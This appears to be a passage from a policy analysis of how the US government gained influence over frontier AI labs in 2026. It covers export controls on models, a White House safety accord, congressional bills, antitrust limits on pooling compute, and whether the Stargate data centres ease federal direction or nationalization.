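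Ten days after the June order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Officials approved a broad launch in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these events amount to a licensing system, even though the order expressly ruled one out.

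The Center is a liberal think tank and a frequent critic of Trump, but its argument is persuasive. OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose access to the market, so it was under pressure when it agreed to a limited release. The Center also concedes that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate, because the model had powerful hacking abilities.

This is the strongest federal direction of frontier AI so far, and it required no control over data centers. Anthropic and OpenAI kept their compute and could still train models on it. A government that mainly wants to keep a dangerous model out of circulation may therefore not need to pool chips. Pooling would be more useful to a government that wanted one lab to progress faster than it could alone.

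#### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an agreement with Trump on the safety of "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI. The agreement covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles (2026), *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

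The Accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026) lists the new ones in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies also aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

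None of these promises concerns who owns compute or how it is allocated. Oracle, Amazon and Microsoft, which own many of the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use, have not signed the agreement. The promises are voluntary, but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering giving the agreement legal force, which could make them more important.

#### Bills in Congress

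Congress has been slower to act. In June 2026, Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* covered a frontier AI bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. By early December, the same newsletter's *The strongest AI bills yet* described three major proposals, none of which had become law: a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act.

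All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Such a limit could bar a lab from using its chips for its most ambitious training runs, but the lab would keep the chips, and no competitor would receive them.

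### Antitrust law and voluntary mergers

Antitrust law makes it difficult for the labs to pool their compute on their own initiative. The Clayton Act forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition, and the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A merger of OpenAI and DeepMind would put 54 percent of the five leading labs' compute under one owner, by Epoch AI's estimates. Courts would also look at sales and other evidence, but the two labs are among the closest competitors in the industry.

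An administration that liked the idea could decline to challenge it, but state attorneys general and private companies could still sue, and a later administration might disagree. The DPA's voluntary agreements would protect some cooperation, but not a full merger. Congress could remove the obstacle by passing an exemption.

This problem was smaller for Stargate LLC because its partners mostly did different jobs. A similar venture between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have drawn much closer scrutiny.

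Antitrust law could therefore give the government bargaining power over labs that want to combine. Officials could offer to support an exemption in return for seats on the merged project's board or a say in how it used its compute. The result would resemble the "soft nationalization" in *AI 2027*, with companies asking for the merger instead of resisting it.

### Whether Stargate makes later direction easier

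Stargate might make a state project easier to create, even if it is not one itself. It concentrates much compute in a few places, so a government order covering only the Abilene site would affect about a million H100-equivalents. In Ohio, the government will also be a landlord and perhaps a part-owner of the power supply. Officials who already know the companies, contracts and sites could act faster in an emergency.

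Ties between the government and the labs have grown in other ways. In May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The following month, Transformer reported that senior officials had discussed acquiring shares in major AI companies, and that Altman had raised the idea of OpenAI voluntarily giving shares to the government. A large enough stake could give the government votes on how a company uses its compute.

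But the government could just as easily direct large data centers that have no connection to Stargate. Amazon's campus for Anthropic in Indiana is about as big as Stargate's Abilene site, and the DPA applies equally to both. Hegseth threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic, which had no part in Stargate. His more immediate leverage came from Anthropic's military contract, which suggests that selling to the government exposes a lab to more pressure than an endorsement or a land lease does.

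Concentration could also make companies harder to direct. The think tank CNAS (2026) finds meaningful concentration in AI infrastructure and models, and warns that circular financing may make it worse. If the military depends on two or three labs, a threat to cut one of them off becomes harder to carry out.

A letter that OpenAI sent to congressional leaders on May 26, 2026 is evidence that the government has little claim on private compute. In it, Lehane (2026) asked for "strategic compute", a dedicated supply of chips, data centers, energy and operators for running advanced AI in national security work. He compared it with the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency stock of oil, and wrote that it should be "available under government control". He also said Washington had underinvested in it. The shortage would be much less urgent if officials could already use the chips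 at Abilene when they needed them.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in this proposal, since the government would need models to run on the new machines. Lehane's example was Venado, a government supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory that has run OpenAI's o3 model for national security research. Agencies with enough machines like Venado would have less reason to commandeer a Stargate site to run finished models, but they would still lack the compute for a very large training run.

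Political pressure for a takeover could also come from outside the national security agencies. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (October 2026), Ackerman argued that oligarchs should not own a technology as dangerous as a weapon of mass destruction. That reasoning is nearly the opposite of the reasoning in *AI 2027*, where officials pool compute to help the leading company beat China.

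So far, the government's closer relations with labs have given it influence over the use and release of models, but none over how compute is divided among them. Several developments would be evidence that Stargate is making direction easier:

- A lease or power contract at a Stargate site reserves computing time for a federal agency, or lets officials choose a new user.
- The government acquires shares in OpenAI, Oracle or SB Energy that carry a vote on how the compute is used.
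- Officials use a priority order to get computing time at a Stargate site, and choose that site because of its federal land or power.
- Stargate's owners give the government access that the owners of similar sites without federal ties refuse.

The agreements for the Ohio gas plants could be an early test of whether federal help leads to federal direction. SB Energy has not yet signed any with a government body, so officials can still ask for computing time or a say in who uses the campus. They have more bargaining power there than at any other American Stargate site, so if they finance the plants and ask for neither, the argument that help leads to direction will be considerably weaker.
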